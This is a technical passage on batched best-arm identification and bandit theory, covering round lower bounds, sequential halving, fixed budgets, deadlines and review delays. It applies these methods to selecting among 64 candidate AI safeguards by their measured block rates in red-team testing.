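The proof needs only one coin, which lands heads with probability ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. The learner has to say which, without knowing the size of Δ. It alternates between two steps:

1. As long as the learner has seen far fewer than 1/Δ² tosses, it can't tell the two cases apart. If it stopped now it would often be wrong, so it has to start another round.
2. The learner has promised to be quick when the gap is Δ, so this next round can't contain many more than 1/Δ² tosses. Now suppose the gap is really much smaller. The results so far look almost the same, so the learner plans the same short round, and afterwards it has again seen far too few tosses for the smaller gap.

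Each repetition adds a round and shrinks the gap by a roughly logarithmic factor, which produces the log log in the formula. The argument would not apply to a learner that ran one enormous round, but that learner would violate the requirement to be quick when the gap is large.

The bound is not very informative for gaps a developer is likely to encounter. With natural logarithms, the ratio is between 2.7 and 3.6 for all gaps from 0.001 to 0.1, and the unspecified constant that multiplies the ratio could bring it below one.

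Tuynman and Degenne proved a lower bound on the number of rounds for each individual case, rather than showing only that hard cases exist. A case's complexity, T*, is roughly the number of trials that an ideal method needs per unit of ln(1/δ), and T_min is the complexity of the easiest case in which the team's method is guaranteed to be efficient. The number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to ln(T*/T_min). Since complexity is proportional to 1/Δ², this is again about log(1/Δ) when the team knows nothing beforehand. If the team does know something, T_min is closer to T* and the bound falls, reaching zero if the team knows T* exactly.

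This bound has explicit constants, so we can calculate how many rounds it requires. For two candidates, δ = 5%, gaps that may differ by a factor of 100 and a method that never exceeds the ideal number of trials, the bound is 0.4 rounds. It reaches one round only when the gaps can differ by a factor of more than a million. The theorem therefore explains how the number of rounds grows, but it doesn't rule out finishing a practical comparison in two or three rounds.

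Their own method, Phased Explore then Track (PET), comes close to the bound. It tests all candidates equally and works out which sets of block rates are still plausible. It then calculates how many trials would settle the hardest of these. If that number exceeds the current allowance, PET doubles the allowance and continues testing equally. Otherwise it runs one more round, large enough to settle the hardest plausible case. The expected number of rounds is at most log₂(T*/T₀) + 5, where T₀ is the team's first guess at the complexity, T*. A team that guesses T* exactly can therefore expect to finish in at most five rounds. The five comes from a few extra rounds that the analysis includes to cover estimation errors, so it is unrelated to log* K and doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

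### Choosing the next round by who has left

Quadrupling the trials makes no use of how many candidates have dropped out. Jin, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Breaking the log(1/∆2) Barrier*, propose a schedule that does. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of trials per survivor in the next round is

4 × (trials per survivor in the last round) + (sum of 1/gap² over the eliminated candidates) / (number of survivors),

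with each gap estimated from the results. The second term is a bonus. The eliminated candidates had to cost at least about the sum in the numerator, so the team can spend that much again on the survivors without multiplying its total by much.

Three examples with K candidates show when this helps. In each, the runner-up trails the best candidate by 1/√K, and ordinary elimination needs on the order of log K rounds.

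In one example with K = 1,000 candidates, the runner-up trails the best by about 0.03 and the other 998 trail by ½. Detecting the runner-up's gap takes 1,000 units of testing. Ordinary elimination takes five rounds to get there, raising the testing per remaining candidate from 4 units to 16, 64, 256 and then 1,024. The new schedule drops the 998 weaker candidates after the first round. For the 4 units used on each of them, the two survivors get 1,996 extra units each, which is enough to finish in round two.

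In another example, there is one candidate at each of ¼, ⅛ and so on down to 1/√K, and all the rest are at ½. Eliminating most candidates after round one again frees enough evaluations for most of the remaining work, and the number of rounds stays constant as K grows.

In the remaining example, about three quarters of the candidates are at ½, and each later level (¼, ⅛ and so on) has a quarter as many as the one before. Removing each level takes about the same amount of evaluation, so the bonus starts out smaller than the ordinary fourfold step. With K = 1,000 it stays smaller throughout. On much longer lists it eventually becomes larger, but the number of rounds still grows almost as fast as log K.

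Jin, Zhang and Zhou prove that their method never needs a higher order of rounds than ordinary elimination, though it adds a logarithmic factor to the number of trials. Their closed-form bound is no use for planning, since it allows about 3,500 rounds for the example with 998 weak candidates out of 1,000. The simulations are more convincing. With 1,000 candidates, their method gave a better trade-off between rounds and trials than ordinary elimination in the first two examples and was indistinguishable from it in the last. It also did better on real ratings of 1,000 films. These results come from only ten runs per setting.

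The team with 64 candidates would gain nothing from the bonus schedule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary elimination tests each surviving candidate for 6.25, 25 and then 100 units, removing one of the three groups each round and using 825 units in total. The bonus raises the second round to 63 units per candidate, which is still too few to remove the runner-up, and the third to 512. The team would use about 2,000 units and still need three rounds. The schedule is worth considering when a long list consists mostly of hopeless candidates but includes two or three good ones that are very close to each other.

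### Three rounds when almost no error is allowed

*Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Tri-BBAI, that needs three rounds whatever the gaps in performance between candidates. Its guarantee holds as δ, the allowed probability of picking the wrong candidate, tends to zero.

At very small δ, an ideal method needs about T* × ln(1/δ) trials, divided among the candidates in proportions that depend on their block rates. The best candidate and its closest rivals get the largest shares. Track-and-Stop, a fully sequential method by Garivier and Kaufmann, reaches this number by recalculating the proportions after every trial. Tri-BBAI calculates them only a few times:

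1. In a pilot round, test every candidate √ln(1/δ) times.
2. Calculate the ideal proportions from the pilot's averages, after moving the averages slightly closer together for safety. Run about T* × ln(1/δ) trials in these proportions, then recalculate and run a correcting round if some candidates need more.
3. Check whether the evidence for the leader is strong enough for an error probability of δ/2. If it is, stop.
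4. If it isn't, test every candidate until it has had (ln(1/δ))² trials and name the leader.

As δ approaches 0, the pilot takes up a negligible share of the rounds, because its length grows with √ln(1/δ) while the total grows with ln(1/δ). The pilot's length still grows without limit, so it becomes as accurate as the team likes. The last step takes many rounds, but it becomes so rare that it doesn't affect the average.

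At ordinary values of δ, the recipe makes little sense. With δ = 5%, the pilot gives each candidate 1.7 trials, and the last step stops at nine. Even with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the pilot gives each candidate fewer than five. For the pilot to reach 100 trials per candidate, δ would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

For finite δ, Jin, Yang and colleagues therefore offer Opt-BBAI, which starts the same way but replaces the last step with successive elimination. Its expected number of rounds is at most of order log(1/Δ) for fixed δ and approaches three as δ approaches zero. The number of trials it uses is close to the sum of 1/Δ², apart from a factor logarithmic in K.

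Opt-BBAI also fixes a weakness of ordinary elimination that matters for safeguards. If the best candidate is eliminated by bad luck and the next two have identical block rates, ordinary elimination compares those two forever. The chance of this is less than δ, but because the comparison never ends, the *expected* numbers of trials and rounds are infinite. A list with a dozen rewordings of the same prompt could easily contain such a pair. Opt-BBAI tracks how many trials it has run since each elimination. When the number gets too high, it retests the eliminated candidates with a stricter error probability. If one of them is better than the current leader, the method stops and returns any remaining candidate. This happens so rarely that a wrong answer is acceptable. A real team would instead put the eliminated candidate back on the list.

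This check doesn't help if the two best candidates are tied. The theory assumes a single best candidate, and a team that can't assume this needs a tolerance.

Jin, Yang and colleagues tested their methods on two sets of ten candidates, one with uniformly distributed mean rewards and one with normally distributed mean rewards. They ran each setting 1,000 times. The table gives average trials, with average rounds in brackets. "Older elimination" is a batched method from 2019 for finding the best few candidates.

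| Set | δ | Track-and-Stop | Tri-BBAI | Opt-BBAI | Older elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10⁻⁴ | 1,770 | 2,990 (3.8) | 3,752 (4.2) | 93,258 (2.0) |
| Uniform | 10⁻⁹ | 3,610 | 8,759 (3.4) | 9,316 (3.6) | 194,568 (2.0) |
| Normal | 10⁻⁷ | 1,256 | 4,218 (3.0) | 4,221 (3.0) | 154,044 (2.0) |
| Normal | 10⁻⁹ | 1,632 | 5,637 (3.0) | 5,662 (3.0) | 194,568 (2.0) |

Track-and-Stop needs a round for every trial, so needing only three or four rounds is a large improvement. The older method shows that saving one or two more rounds can take many more trials.

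The number of rounds falls towards three, as the theory predicts, but the number of trials doesn't match the theory as well. Tri-BBAI should need no more trials than Track-and-Stop as δ tends to zero. In the normal set, it needed 10% more at δ = 10%, but 3.6 times as many at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The ratio must eventually fall again, but only at error probabilities too small to matter in practice. Jin, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods use more trials than Track-and-Stop and leave closing the gap to future work.

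The result at δ = 10% is the most useful for a developer. Tri-BBAI took 334 trials and 3.9 rounds on average, and identified the right candidate in 98.3% of runs. So about four rounds were enough to come within a tenth of a fully sequential method, at least for ten candidates that were fairly easy to tell apart.

Tuynman and Degenne got a less favourable result at δ = 5%, also with ten candidates. The best had a mean of 1, the others had means between 0.6 and 0.9, and the results had a variance of 1. PET and Opt-BBAI needed similarly few rounds, but Opt-BBAI used more trials, apparently because its rounds are too large for such a moderate δ. They ran Opt-BBAI with the parameters from its theorem. A team using Opt-BBAI should instead choose the pilot size by simulation.

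### Why the three answers agree

With only two candidates, a team that knows the gap is 0.1 can calculate how many trials it needs and finish in one round, which matches log* 2 = 1. If the team doesn't know the gap, it faces the coin problem of Tao and colleagues, and the number of rounds grows with log(1/Δ). Aggressive elimination uses its rounds to find the best candidate on a long list. When the gaps are unknown, elimination also has to find out how small the smallest gap is, which is no easier with a short list.

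| Rounds | What the team knows | Error probability δ | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| log* K, at most five | A lower limit on the smallest gap | Any fixed value | Order of K/Δ² |
| About log(1/Δ) | Nothing about the gaps | Any fixed value | Close to the sum of 1/Δ² |
| Three | Nothing about the gaps | Tends to zero | Ideal in the limit, without control at fixed δ |

The trials column matters as much as the others. A team that knows nothing about the gaps and accepts a tolerance of 0.02 can finish in one round if it runs the 1.1 million trials calculated earlier for 64 candidates. It needs all of those trials whether the best safeguard leads by 0.02 or by 0.4. The lower bound of log(1/Δ) rounds doesn't apply, because it covers only methods that stop after fewer trials when the gaps are large.

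Tri-BBAI is consistent with the bound for a different reason. For a fixed gap, a small enough δ makes the pilot long enough to measure that gap, and makes the main round so large that the pilot adds a negligible share of the trials. The team then effectively knows the gap after one round. At a fixed δ, however, some gaps are always too small for the pilot to detect, and Tri-BBAI's trials are then not guaranteed to stay near the ideal number. Tuynman and Degenne point out that their lower bound then allows three rounds, since it rises only for methods that keep their number of trials under control.

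A developer with δ = 5% and a few dozen candidates is in the middle row of the table, but a tolerance and a sensible first round remove most of the range of gaps that the logarithm covers, so the 64-candidate team needs about five rounds rather than nine or more.

### Selecting every candidate above a threshold

Sometimes a developer wants all the safeguards that are good enough and not just the best one. It may plan to combine several, or a policy may require a block rate of at least 90%. Dropping candidates that exceed a limit on false refusals is the same kind of problem, with harmless prompts in place of attacks. Bandit researchers call it the thresholding problem. (Choosing a fixed number of candidates, such as the best five, is a different task. Agarwal and colleagues solve it in the same log* K rounds, with log(1/δ) replaced by log(k/δ) for the best k.)

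With a threshold, a candidate's difficulty depends on its distance d from the threshold and not on its gap to the best. The team compares each average with a fixed number instead of another noisy average, so Hoeffding's bound becomes exp(−2n·w²) instead of exp(−n·w²), which halves the trials needed for the same distance. Candidates can leave the test on either side, as clear passes or clear failures. With K candidates and M rounds, the same reasoning as for the elimination margin gives

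n = 2 × ln(2KM/δ) / d²

trials for a candidate at distance d.

The number of trials needed to divide candidates into passes and failures depends heavily on the threshold, and it can be large even when the best candidate is easy to find. For the same 64 candidates, with three rounds and δ = 5%, a threshold 0.05 below the best, halfway to the runner-up, requires 27,973 trials, slightly more than the 25,724 needed to find the best. If the threshold is 0.3 below the best, 62 of the candidates are only 0.1 away from it, and the total rises to 111,627.

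Tuynman and Degenne prove that their lower bound on rounds and their upper bound for PET also hold for thresholding. Thresholding with unknown distances from the threshold therefore takes about as many rounds as finding the best candidate with unknown gaps, and the number grows with the logarithm of the complexity. PET's equal testing is wasteful here, since its bound on trials contains an extra factor of K. Tuynman and Degenne leave open how to avoid this factor in general, but for thresholding a team can stop testing each candidate once its average is clearly on one side of the threshold.

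They also tested a version of Track-and-Stop that updates only between rounds, which looked like a good alternative to PET for finding the best of ten candidates. But when the task was to compare two candidates with means of 0.5 and 0.6 against a threshold of 0.6, it needed many trials on average and PET didn't. A candidate exactly at the threshold is as troublesome as a tie for first place, because no number of trials will place it on either side. A developer with a 90% requirement should decide beforehand how to treat a safeguard that is still within, say, one percentage point of 90% when the last round ends.

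## How many rounds when the trials or the deadline are fixed in advance

A team that has bought a set number of tester hours has a fixed budget. At 100 attempts per hour, 240 hours allow 24,000 trials. The team can then plan its rounds easily, because it can decide beforehand how many candidates to keep after each one.

### Sequential halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, the standard method. For K candidates, it divides the trials equally among log₂ K rounds (rounded up). Each round splits its trials equally among the remaining candidates and keeps the better half, until one is left. The method uses no elimination margin and requires no guess about the gaps between candidates.

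With 64 candidates and 24,000 trials, halving the candidates each round takes six rounds of 4,000 trials, or 18 weeks if each review takes three weeks. A team with less time could keep only a quarter of the candidates each round, which takes three rounds of 8,000 trials, or nine weeks.

| Candidates still in the test | Trials each, six rounds | Trials each, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62 | 125 |
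| 32 | 125 | – |
| 16 | 250 | 500 |
| 8 | 500 | – |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | – |

Each finalist gets 2,000 trials in the last round of either plan. Counting earlier rounds, the two finalists in the six-round plan have had 3,937 trials each, while the four finalists in the three-round plan have had 2,625 each. The final comparison is therefore more precise with six rounds.

With six rounds, the best candidate drops out in round one only if at least 32 rivals score higher over 62 trials. If the team instead keeps a quarter of the candidates, 16 rivals are enough to eliminate it, but they have to score higher over 125 trials. These two differences nearly cancel. If all 63 rivals trail by 0.1, the best candidate has about a 6% chance of dropping out in round one under either plan.

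The next table gives the total probability of a wrong choice for two lists of 64 candidates and adds one-round and two-round plans. The figures come from a normal approximation for block rates near 50%, and each cut uses only the latest round's results.

| Rounds | Candidates tested in each round | All rivals 0.1 behind | Runner-up 0.05 behind, others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 64, 8 | 6% | 0.3% |
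| 3 | 64, 16, 4 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 | 7% | 0.2% |

Extra rounds hardly help when all rivals are equally close. If only one is close, the second round cuts the error probability by a factor of almost 30, but going from three rounds to six gains nothing. About half of the six-round plan's remaining error comes from its light first round. Pooling the results of all rounds would help the six-round plan a little more than the others, so the difference between error probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% means little.

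### What the error bounds guarantee

Halving works because the best candidate can survive a cut even if many weaker ones outscore it. When m candidates are left, the best one drops out only if at least m/2 rivals score higher. At most m/4 of these can come from the strongest quarter, whose members may be hard to tell from the best. So at least m/4 of the other 3m/4, or one in three, must also score higher. Each of those 3m/4 trails the best in true quality by at least as much as the candidate ranked m/4 does, so Hoeffding's bound limits the expected share that score higher by luck. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a third of them do is at most three times that expected share.

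Adding up the rounds gives a bound that Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, state for scores between 0 and 1:

P(wrong choice) ≤ 3 × log₂ K × exp(−T / (8 × H₂ × log₂ K)).

H₂ is the largest value obtained by ranking the candidates from best to worst and dividing each one's rank by the square of its gap. If the runner-up trails by 0.05 and the others by 0.2, the runner-up gives 2/0.05² = 800 and the last candidate 64/0.2² = 1,600, so H₂ is 1,600. With 24,000 trials the bound is 13, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the direct calculation gave 0.2%. The bound falls to 5% only at about 450,000 trials. It is useful for understanding how the error shrinks as T grows, but too loose to set a budget by.

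Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that the logarithm of K in the exponent has to be there. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior candidates. For any method, there is a problem on which

P(wrong choice) ≥ (1/6) × exp(−400 × T / (H × ln K)).

A fixed-budget team needs on the order of H × log K × log(1/δ) trials on such a problem, while a fixed-confidence team can manage with on the order of H × log(1/δ) when δ is small. Many researchers had expected the two settings to need the same number of trials. They differ because a fixed-confidence team can find out during testing that its problem is hard and keep going, while a fixed-budget team has to divide its trials before it knows which candidates need them. In the proof, the fixed-budget team even has a list of K possible problems, each with a different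 best candidate and its own level of difficulty, but no division of the trials works well for all of them.

The theorem covers learners that react after every trial, so no number of rounds removes the extra logarithm. It applies only to very large budgets. It requires H to be allowed to reach 11K², and for 64 candidates its conditions hold only from about 54 million trials.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, compares adaptive methods with an informed tester who knows all the block rates, divides the trials in the best possible way and tests in a single round. With three or more candidates, no adaptive method can match this tester on every problem. For each candidate, Goldberger constructs a problem in which that candidate needs a certain share of the trials. The shares add up to at least 1 + (ln K)/8 times the whole budget, so the logarithm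 appears here too. For 64 candidates the exact sum is about 3.1, so every method has some problem on which it needs about three times as many trials as the informed tester to reach a very small error probability.

### Fixed budgets in few rounds

Whether two rounds are always better than one was an open question until recently. Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, proved that a suitable two-round test beats equal testing in one round on every problem with at least three candidates. "Beats" means that the error shrinks at a faster exponential rate as T grows, for normally distributed results with equal variances. The first round has to be large. If the team keeps r candidates for round two, their condition is that round one gets more than

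1/2 + 1/(2r)

of all trials. The reason it can be as small as about half is that a candidate misses the cut only by falling behind r rivals at once, which is much less likely than falling behind one.

For 64 candidates and 24,000 trials, keeping 16 requires more than 12,750 trials in round one, and keeping four requires more than 15,000. The two-round plan in the table keeps eight but uses only half its trials in round one, short of the required 56%. With all rivals equally far behind, a single round would therefore do better at some very large T, but at 24,000 trials the two-round plan is still better. Sequential halving is much further below its requirement, because it uses only a sixth of its trials in the first round. Successive rejects, an older method by Audibert and colleagues that drops one candidate per round, has a similar weakness. Imbens and colleagues point out that equal testing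 beats it when all inferior candidates are identical. For 64 candidates, it would also take 63 rounds, or more than three and a half years of reviews.

Imbens and colleagues also simulated their design on data resembling a charity experiment with four fundraising offers. Only 2% of the people approached gave anything, so the results were mostly zeros and far from normally distributed, as they would be when counting the rare failures of a good safeguard. The adaptive design used two thirds of the sample to drop one offer and the rest to compare the other three. Over 10,000 runs, it did about as well as equal testing in small samples, where both often chose wrongly, and its error fell faster as the sample grew. Imbens and colleagues leave open how to attach a p-value to the winner, which a developer would want before claiming that its chosen safeguard is the best.

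Sometimes reviewers return scores in lots of a fixed size that don't line up with the planned cuts. A lot may then contain the last trials of one halving round and the first of the next, and the team has to choose some of the survivors before the round is complete. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, solve this by finishing all of one candidate's trials before starting the next candidate's, and promoting only candidates whose trials are complete. With lots of b trials, their version makes exactly the same choice as ordinary halving if the number of lots is at least

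max(4, K/b) × log₂ K (rounded up).

For 64 candidates and 24,000 trials, 24 batches of 1,000 are enough for batched halving to match ordinary halving. In 10,000 simulated problems with enough batches, the two always picked the same candidate. With fewer batches, though still more than the number of halving rounds, the average shortfall was only about 1% higher than with ordinary halving. A version that spread each batch evenly over the candidates had a shortfall about 6% higher.

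These simulations don't cover fewer than log₂ K rounds, and some other methods lose more accuracy when the number of rounds is cut. *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (2026) looks for the best five of 20 to 100 candidates with a budget of 50 trials per candidate. It reports that going from 100 batches to ten lowered the probability of a correct selection by up to 12% for its own method, TEAk, and by up to 29% for BatchSAR, a batched relative of successive rejects. Picking five winners with so few trials is harder than picking one, but the result suggests that cutting rounds may be risky for teams that spread a small budget over many candidates.

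Long lists are easier to handle if the team cares about shortfall, meaning how far its pick falls below the best candidate. *Best Arm Identification in Batched Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2023) studies many candidates with few rounds and at most one trial of each candidate per round. According to the paper, the usual error bounds are hardly useful when there are K candidates and fewer than about log K rounds. Its method therefore cuts aggressively at first, judging each candidate only against a threshold. This loses some good candidates, which is acceptable because a long list contains others that are almost as good.

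Unmodified sequential halving benefits from near-ties. *Revisiting Simple Regret* bounds the probability that it returns a candidate more than ε below the best. The bound holds for every ε at once, although the method never uses ε. Suppose that 12 of 64 candidates, all rewordings of one prompt, lie within 0.01 of the best and the other 52 trail by 0.2. If the smallest gap is 0.001, H₂ is at least two million. The corresponding measure of difficulty for ε = 0.02 is only 1,600/12 ≈ 133, because any of the 12 is good enough.

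### A deadline with as many trials as needed

A launch date can limit the number of rounds while leaving money for more trials. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (Thananjeyan, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine search that must finish within a year. Each round of monitoring takes two months, so there is time for six rounds. The team has to find a candidate within ε of the best in M rounds, with error probability at most δ, using as few trials as possible.

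Elastic Batch Racing is a form of successive elimination. After round m of M, each survivor has had a number of trials proportional to ε^(−2m/M). This total grows by a factor of ε^(−2/M) each round and reaches the order of 1/ε² in the last, which is enough to compare any two candidates to within ε. As with any geometric schedule, a candidate may get up to one growth factor, ε^(−2/M), times the trials it needed. Apart from constants and logarithms, the deadline therefore multiplies the number of trials a fully sequential method needs by at most this factor.

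| Rounds M | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The penalty falls to about 2.7 once M reaches 2 × ln(1/ε), which is about eight rounds for a tolerance of 0.02.

Suppose the team tests the earlier list of 64 candidates, with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, using ε = 0.02, δ = 5% and M = 3. With the same elimination margin as before, the reviews come after about 121, 1,645 and 22,300 trials per survivor. By the normal approximation, round one removes all but one or two of the 55 weakest, and round two has about a 93% chance of leaving only the best. If it does, the team finishes after about 23,000 trials in total. Otherwise it needs a third round of about 41,000 more. The published version of Elastic Batch Racing has much larger constants,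 which would give each candidate almost 9,000 trials in round one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues show that with two candidates and two rounds, no method can avoid the penalty, which is 1/ε in this case. If round one has far fewer than 1/ε trials, the team can't tell a gap of √ε from a gap of ε. To be safe, it must run about 1/ε² trials in round two, although 1/ε would have been enough for the larger gap. If round one has 1/ε trials or more, the team wastes almost all of them when the gap is close to 1, because a few would have been enough. For ε = 0.02, 1/ε is 50 trials, 1/ε² is 2,500 trials, and √ε is a gap of about 0.14.

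For more than two rounds, the proven lower bound covers only methods that fix in advance how many trials a candidate gets in each round if tested. A method that chooses its round sizes based on earlier results might do better. The constants are also small, so for blocked-or-not scores, the two-round bound exceeds the number of trials a fully sequential method needs only when ε is below 0.0025.

This penalty is compatible with the finding that a team that knows the smallest gap needs only log* K rounds, because the two results use different benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues compare their method with what the hardest list requires, where every rival is only just behind the best candidate. A single round already needs only a logarithmic factor more than that. Thananjeyan and colleagues compare theirs with what the actual list requires. For the 64 candidates and ε = 0.02, the hardest list requires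 K/ε² = 160,000 units, while the sum of 1/(Δ + ε)² over the actual candidates is about 595. The difference between these figures accounts for most of the evaluation that extra rounds can save.

Their simulations show the same difference. With 100 candidates and a tolerance of 0.01, Elastic Batch Racing needed orders of magnitude fewer trials as the number of rounds grew. Agarwal and colleagues' method, run with ε in place of the unknown gap, needed more trials with more rounds, because it kept nearly all candidates until the last few rounds. All the methods found a good enough candidate in every run, although δ allowed failure in 1% of runs, so their margins were wider than necessary.

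Many red-team exercises have both a fixed number of tester hours and a fixed number of rounds. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave this combined problem to future work. A team can calculate or simulate its error probability for several plausible sets of gaps, as in the table for 24,000 trials, and use the results to choose how many safeguards to cut in each round.

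## Whether the bounds survive a fixed review delay

The bounds so far assume that a round's scores are available as soon as its trials end. The team with 64 candidates gets its scores three weeks later. If the team stops testing until then, it needs the same number of trials as before, but the project takes longer. On a live service, attacks continue while the reviewers work, and every attack that a better safeguard would have blocked adds to the regret.

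### Waiting in the laboratory

Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018), in *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, studied problems such as finding the charging policy that makes a battery last longest, where each result takes a long time to arrive. A method designed for immediate results can ignore the time spent waiting. It then needs as many trials as before, and its total time is the sum of their delays. Rounds shorten this considerably, because all the trials in a round wait together:

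calendar time = testing time + M × review delay.

Suppose ten testers each work 30 hours a week and make 100 attempts an hour, for a total of 30,000 attempts a week. The table applies this rate to the earlier plans for 64 candidates, which needed 228,672, 44,477 and 25,724 trials.

| Rounds | Weeks of testing | Total weeks, three-week reviews | Total weeks, three-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
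| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 2.1 |

An extra round shortens the project only if it saves more testing time than one review takes. The third round saves about four days of testing, so if speed is all that matters, it's worth adding when a review takes three days but not when it takes three weeks.

Grover and colleagues shorten the wait by using partial results, such as measurements taken while a battery is still being charged, to drop candidates before their trials finish. Compared with methods that ignored partial results, this cut the total time by 15.6% on average for batteries and by 80.8% for tuning an optimization program. The time saved depends on how well the partial results predict the final one.

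The testers could also keep attacking all 64 candidates during the review. Similarly, clinical trials often keep recruiting patients while earlier patients' outcomes are pending. *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2025) gives an example with three treatments and a control, tested in up to four stages of 50 patients per group. The trial can recruit 800 patients in two years, but each outcome takes a year. By the time the outcomes of the first 200 patients are known, the trial has recruited another 400. If two treatments then drop out and the third leaves after stage three, the trial has used 600 patients instead of the 400 needed with immediate outcomes.

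Mukherjee and Wason simulated a range of trial designs and found that a trial typically loses more than half of its expected saving in patients once the delay exceeds a third of the full recruitment time. The number of stages made little difference. For the 64 candidates, full recruitment corresponds to the 7.6 weeks of testing in a single round, so a three-week review exceeds that threshold. In those three weeks the testers could make 90,000 attempts, three and a half times as many as the three-round plan needs in total. The team would do better to give the testers other work during the review.

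### Waiting on a live service

Bandit theorists measure delay in uses because regret accumulates with each use. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million conversations, a service with about 240,000 conversations a day faces roughly 500 attacks in three weeks and 10,000 in 60 weeks, so the delay d is 500 and T is 10,000.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback*, show how to convert any batched method into one that tolerates delay. The method must set its plan at the start of each round, along with a rule for when it has enough results. The argument for a fixed delay is short:

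1. The learner plans a round of n uses as if there were no delay.
2. It keeps following the plan until the results of those n uses have arrived. The last one arrives d uses late, so the round has d extra uses.
3. The learner now has the same n results that it would have had without delay, so it makes the same decision. The bound for the undelayed method still covers the planned uses.
4. An extra use costs at most 1, because scores lie between 0 and 1. Each round therefore adds at most d.

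Adding up the rounds gives

regret with delay ≤ regret bound without delay + M × d.

For random delays, Yang and colleagues replace d with the expected delay plus an allowance that grows at most logarithmically with T, provided that extremely long delays are rare. Plugging in BaSE with about log T rounds, they get regret of order

K × log T / Δ + (expected delay) × log T,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The first term is BaSE's usual gap-dependent bound, and the second is the cost of waiting. If a team only wants the worst-case guarantee, it needs about log log T rounds, and the same theorem gives roughly √(KT) plus the delay times log log T.

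### Elimination without rounds

If reviewers return each score separately, a learner can act on every score as it arrives, though each is still d uses old. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, proved that ordinary successive elimination then has regret of order

(sum of 1/Δ) × log T + d.

The delay appears in the bound once instead of M times. Suppose a candidate has had enough trials for the rule to remove it, but the reviewers haven't returned the deciding scores. The surviving candidates take turns, so if s remain, this one gets only about d/s more uses before the rule removes it. Over all the eliminations, these extra uses total at most d × (1/K + … + 1/2), which is less than d × ln K. A finer argument removes the ln K factor, because candidates removed late are nearly as good as the best and each extra use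 of them loses little.

Taking turns among the candidates helps elimination when scores are delayed. UCB, another standard method, always picks the candidate with the highest plausible score, so it can use one candidate d times before it learns anything new, then do the same with the next. Lancewicki and colleagues construct a case in which this adds regret of order K × d. In their simulations with 20 candidates, UCB did better than elimination without delay, but elimination did better once the delay reached around 200 uses.

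Yang and colleagues describe their BaSE result as matching this one up to a factor of log T in the delay term. Its main term is also weaker, because it contains K/Δ instead of the sum of 1/Δ. So the reduction doesn't improve on the earlier bound for ordinary bandits, but it's useful to a team whose reviewers return scores only in rounds and also covers much more complicated decision problems.

### What survives with 64 candidates

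With K = 64 and T = 10,000, √(KT) is 800. Four rounds with a delay of 500 can add 4 × 500 = 2,000. The bound survives in the sense that its growth rate in T is unchanged, but the delay term is two and a half times as large as the term that the theory was built to control. (The figure of 800 leaves out constants and logarithms, so the comparison is rough.)

The usual reassurance is that an additive term becomes negligible as T grows. That depends on why T grows.

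| Situation | Attacks T | Delay d in attacks | √(KT) | 4 × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10,000 | 500 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Same traffic for 100 times as long | 1,000,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 times the traffic for 60 weeks | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 |

The delay becomes negligible only in the middle row, where the process takes 115 years. A developer is far more likely to face a million attacks because its service is popular than because it has waited that long. Each three-week review delay then spans more attacks, and four delays still take up a fifth of the 60 weeks. On a busy service, the review delay matters more than the choice of bandit algorithm.

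However, M × d is a pessimistic figure. BaSE's last round only uses the winner, so the team doesn't have to wait for any scores after it. Four rounds therefore contain three waits, which lowers the extra term to 1,500. (A laboratory team can't skip its last wait, because it needs those scores to choose.)

The bound also assumes that every extra use adds the maximum regret of 1. In a live test of the 64 candidates, the average gap is 0.37 while all of them are in use, 0.17 once nine are left and 0.05 once two are left. Three waits of 500 attacks, one at each stage, therefore add regret of about 184, 83 and 25, or 292 in total. The three rounds of testing add about 6,500 and take 25,724 attacks, so a service with only 10,000 attacks couldn't finish them.

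Each wait can add less regret than the one before, because elimination removes the weaker candidates. On the quadrupling schedule from earlier, candidates that survive the first, second and third reviews are almost certainly within 0.43, 0.21 and 0.11 of the best, respectively. Four waits of 500 rounds would add at most about 875 to the regret.

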